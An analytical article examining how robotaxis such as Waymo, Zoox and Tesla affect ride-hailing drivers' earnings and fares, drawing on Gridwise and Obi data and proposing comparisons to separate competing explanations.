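The main evidence that robotaxis take existing trips comes from Gridwise, which tracks the work and earnings of ride-hailing drivers. Gridwise (2026) reported in January that trips per hour fell 5.3% in five robotaxi cities (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco), compared with 2.6% nationwide. Hourly pay before expenses fell in three of the five cities while rising nationally. Gridwise sells data to robotaxi operators (*Build and optimize your AV fleet operations with actionable insights*), so it benefits from attention to the subject, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm to drivers.

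Gridwise cautions that it can't attribute the difference to robotaxis, according to Quartz's *Autonomous vehicles disrupt rideshare economy*. Quartz also reports that drivers' utilisation fell by 2.5% in the robotaxi cities and 2.1% nationally. If drivers in the robotaxi cities made 5.3% fewer trips per hour but carried passengers for only 2.5% less of their time, each trip must have taken about 3% longer, compared with about 0.5% longer nationally. Most of the extra fall in trips per hour therefore came from longer trips rather than more waiting. Robotaxis may be taking the short trips, though heavier traffic would have the same effect.

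The average also hides large differences between cities. Gridwise's *How Are Robotaxis Affecting Driver Pay in AV Cities?* gives figures from an earlier comparison.

| Place | Trips per hour | Monthly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −9.9% | −18.4% |
| San Francisco | −5.1% | +7.8% |
| Phoenix | +0.9% | −9.0% |
| Austin | +1.3% | −7.0% |
| Nationwide | −2.7% | +8.0% |

Drivers in Phoenix made slightly more trips an hour, unlike drivers in Los Angeles, even though Waymo has been in Phoenix longest and takes a similar share of spending in both cities. This suggests that robotaxis were not the main cause.

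Trips per driver per hour can also fall while the market grows. If 100 drivers average two trips an hour, the city gets 200 trips an hour. If ten more drivers start work and the average drops to 1.9, the city gets 209, so total trips rise 4.5% even though each driver makes 5% fewer. This could have happened in San Francisco. Underscore SF's *In San Francisco Waymo has now bested Lyft* mentions that the number of drivers there rose as Waymo expanded. Gridwise's figures are therefore compatible with Lyft's 20% growth.

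Gridwise's newer figures, in *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, don't show a collapse in drivers' pay either. They compare the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. In San Francisco, the typical fare stayed at $16.95, but the amount Uber or Lyft kept fell from $3.10 to $1.64, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. The percentage of the fare that the companies kept fell in all five robotaxi cities and rose in the rest of the country.

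Uber and Lyft may be taking a smaller cut to keep enough drivers to compete with Waymo. If so, the benefits of competition in San Francisco have gone mainly to drivers, and unchanged fares won't bring in many new riders. But the companies' cut fell by 46% in San Francisco and only 3% in Los Angeles, and neither robotaxis nor insurance explains that difference well, because both cities have large Waymo fleets and the same state insurance rules.

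### Waymo's shrinking premium

Robotaxis could enlarge the market more directly by becoming cheaper. Platform Aeronaut wrote in August 2026 that Waymo's premium over Uber had narrowed from 30–40% in mid-2025 to about 13%. Those numbers appear to come from two studies by Obi, which runs a price-comparison service and so benefits when people notice that fares differ.

For the first study, Obi collected nearly 90,000 price offers in San Francisco between 25 March and 25 April 2025 and compared requests for the same routes at the same times, CleanTechnica reports. The second covered 94,348 rides between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026, according to TechYes, and added the South Bay, the area around San Jose. The Waymo and Uber averages from the second study are rounded.

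| Average fare | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.70 | −4% |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.50 | +12% |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | +7% |
| Tesla | – | $8.17 | – |
| Waymo's premium over Uber | 31% | 13% | |
| Waymo's premium over Lyft | 41% | 27% | |

The "30–40%" figure seems to combine Waymo's premiums over Uber and Lyft. Waymo's premium over Uber alone was 31%, and it shrank mostly because Uber got more expensive. The gap narrowed by $2.65, of which $1.92 came from Uber's higher fares and 73 cents from Waymo's lower ones. If Waymo hadn't cut its fares, its premium would still have fallen to 17%.

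Even Uber's increase may partly reflect when and where the second study was done. It ran from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day, when busy nights can push fares up, and covered a larger area than the first. Uber has since said that its San Francisco prices fell in 2026. Unless Waymo also cut its fares, its premium could now exceed 13%.

On the other hand, listed fares may not reflect discounts. Uber said in February that robotaxi companies' spending on promotions in San Francisco had risen steadily through 2025, so Waymo's effective fares may have fallen by more than 4%. In Singapore, by contrast, effective fares rose after Uber left.

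### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox appears to charge more than Uber and Lyft, but it isn't clear how much more. Platform Aeronaut reports that Zoox's launch fares averaged $22.62 on six routes along the Las Vegas Strip, 57% more than Lyft's $14.44, but it doesn't say how many quotes it collected. The Lyft figure is also identical to Obi's San Francisco average from spring 2025. That could be a coincidence, or somebody may have compared Las Vegas fares with an old average from another city. TechSpot described Zoox's fares in September as only slightly higher than Uber's and Lyft's, which is hard to reconcile with a 57% premium.

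A high launch price from Zoox wouldn't be surprising, because it had only about 50 vehicles and could fill them with tourists who wanted to try a car with no steering wheel. Its future fares will be more informative, now that Waymo and Motional compete with it in Las Vegas.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's fares rarely passed $10, and Obi (2026) calculated that it charged less than half as much per kilometre as Waymo, Uber or Lyft. Tesla still had a person in every car, so these weren't robotaxi rides in the sense used here, and it was probably subsidising them, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). Axios also found that Tesla didn't raise fares at busy times. That helps explain the long waits, because higher fares would have discouraged some people from requesting the same few cars.

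### Why Waymo cut its fares

Waymo's 4% fare cut in San Francisco may have been a response to Tesla, but it was small given that Tesla was charging less than half as much. Riders who have to wait a long time for a Tesla may not consider it much of an alternative.

Cheaper vehicles can't have contributed much by then, because the Ojai only entered service in 2026, but they could matter a lot from now on. If a car gives 20 rides a day for five years, a $75,000 Ojai costs about $2 per ride, while one of the older Jaguars costs nearly $5 even at the lowest estimate of $175,000. Waymo could pass on some of that saving to riders, with or without competition.

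The size of Waymo's fleet seems the most plausible of these explanations. A company with more cars than it can keep busy has a reason to cut fares, and there is some evidence that Waymo does this in Los Angeles. Uber estimated in February that robotaxi rides there cost about 20% less than equivalent rides on UberX, its standard service, while in San Francisco they cost at least 15% more. It also estimated that each robotaxi in Los Angeles gave about half as many rides a day as one in San Francisco.

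Waymo had no driverless competitor selling rides in either city, so competition between robotaxi companies probably doesn't explain the difference. Waymo may need lower fares to fill its cars in Los Angeles, because its fleet there is about twice as dense, by Bloomberg's counts, and trips are longer. Uber does have an interest in portraying companies with their own apps as short of riders.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

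Each explanation predicts that Waymo's fares will fall in different places.

| Main cause | Where Waymo's fares should fall most |
|---|---|
| New rivals | Cities where another robotaxi company has just opened, such as Las Vegas |
| A larger fleet | Cities where Waymo adds the most cars for each rider, with or without rivals |
| Cheaper vehicles | Cities where Ojais replace Jaguars, even if the fleet stays the same size |

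Dallas would be a better place than Austin to test how competition from Tesla affects Waymo's fares. Austin has the most direct competition between the two companies, but it is a poor place for the test because passengers there book Waymo's cars through Uber. Researchers could compare how Waymo's fares changed in Dallas after Tesla opened there with how they changed over the same period in Phoenix, where Tesla has no driverless service. They would also need to account for how many cars Waymo added in each city, because it has been expanding quickly in Texas.

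Researchers measuring how competition affects fares should compare fares in dollars, after discounts, for the same routes and hours. Waymo's percentage premium over Uber would be a misleading measure. If Tesla's arrival made Waymo and Uber both cut their fares by 10%, riders would pay less, but the premium wouldn't change.

The fare cuts so far are too small to have enlarged the market much. Waymo receives about 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco, so its 4% cut lowers the average fare in the city by about 0.6%. If 10% higher fares reduce rides by about 6%, as Rosaia assumes, this drop would increase rides by less than 0.4%. If every company halved its fares, bringing them close to Tesla's, the same assumption implies about 50% more rides. But Tesla set those fares while still paying someone to sit in each car, so they don't yet show that a robotaxi company can make money at such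 prices.
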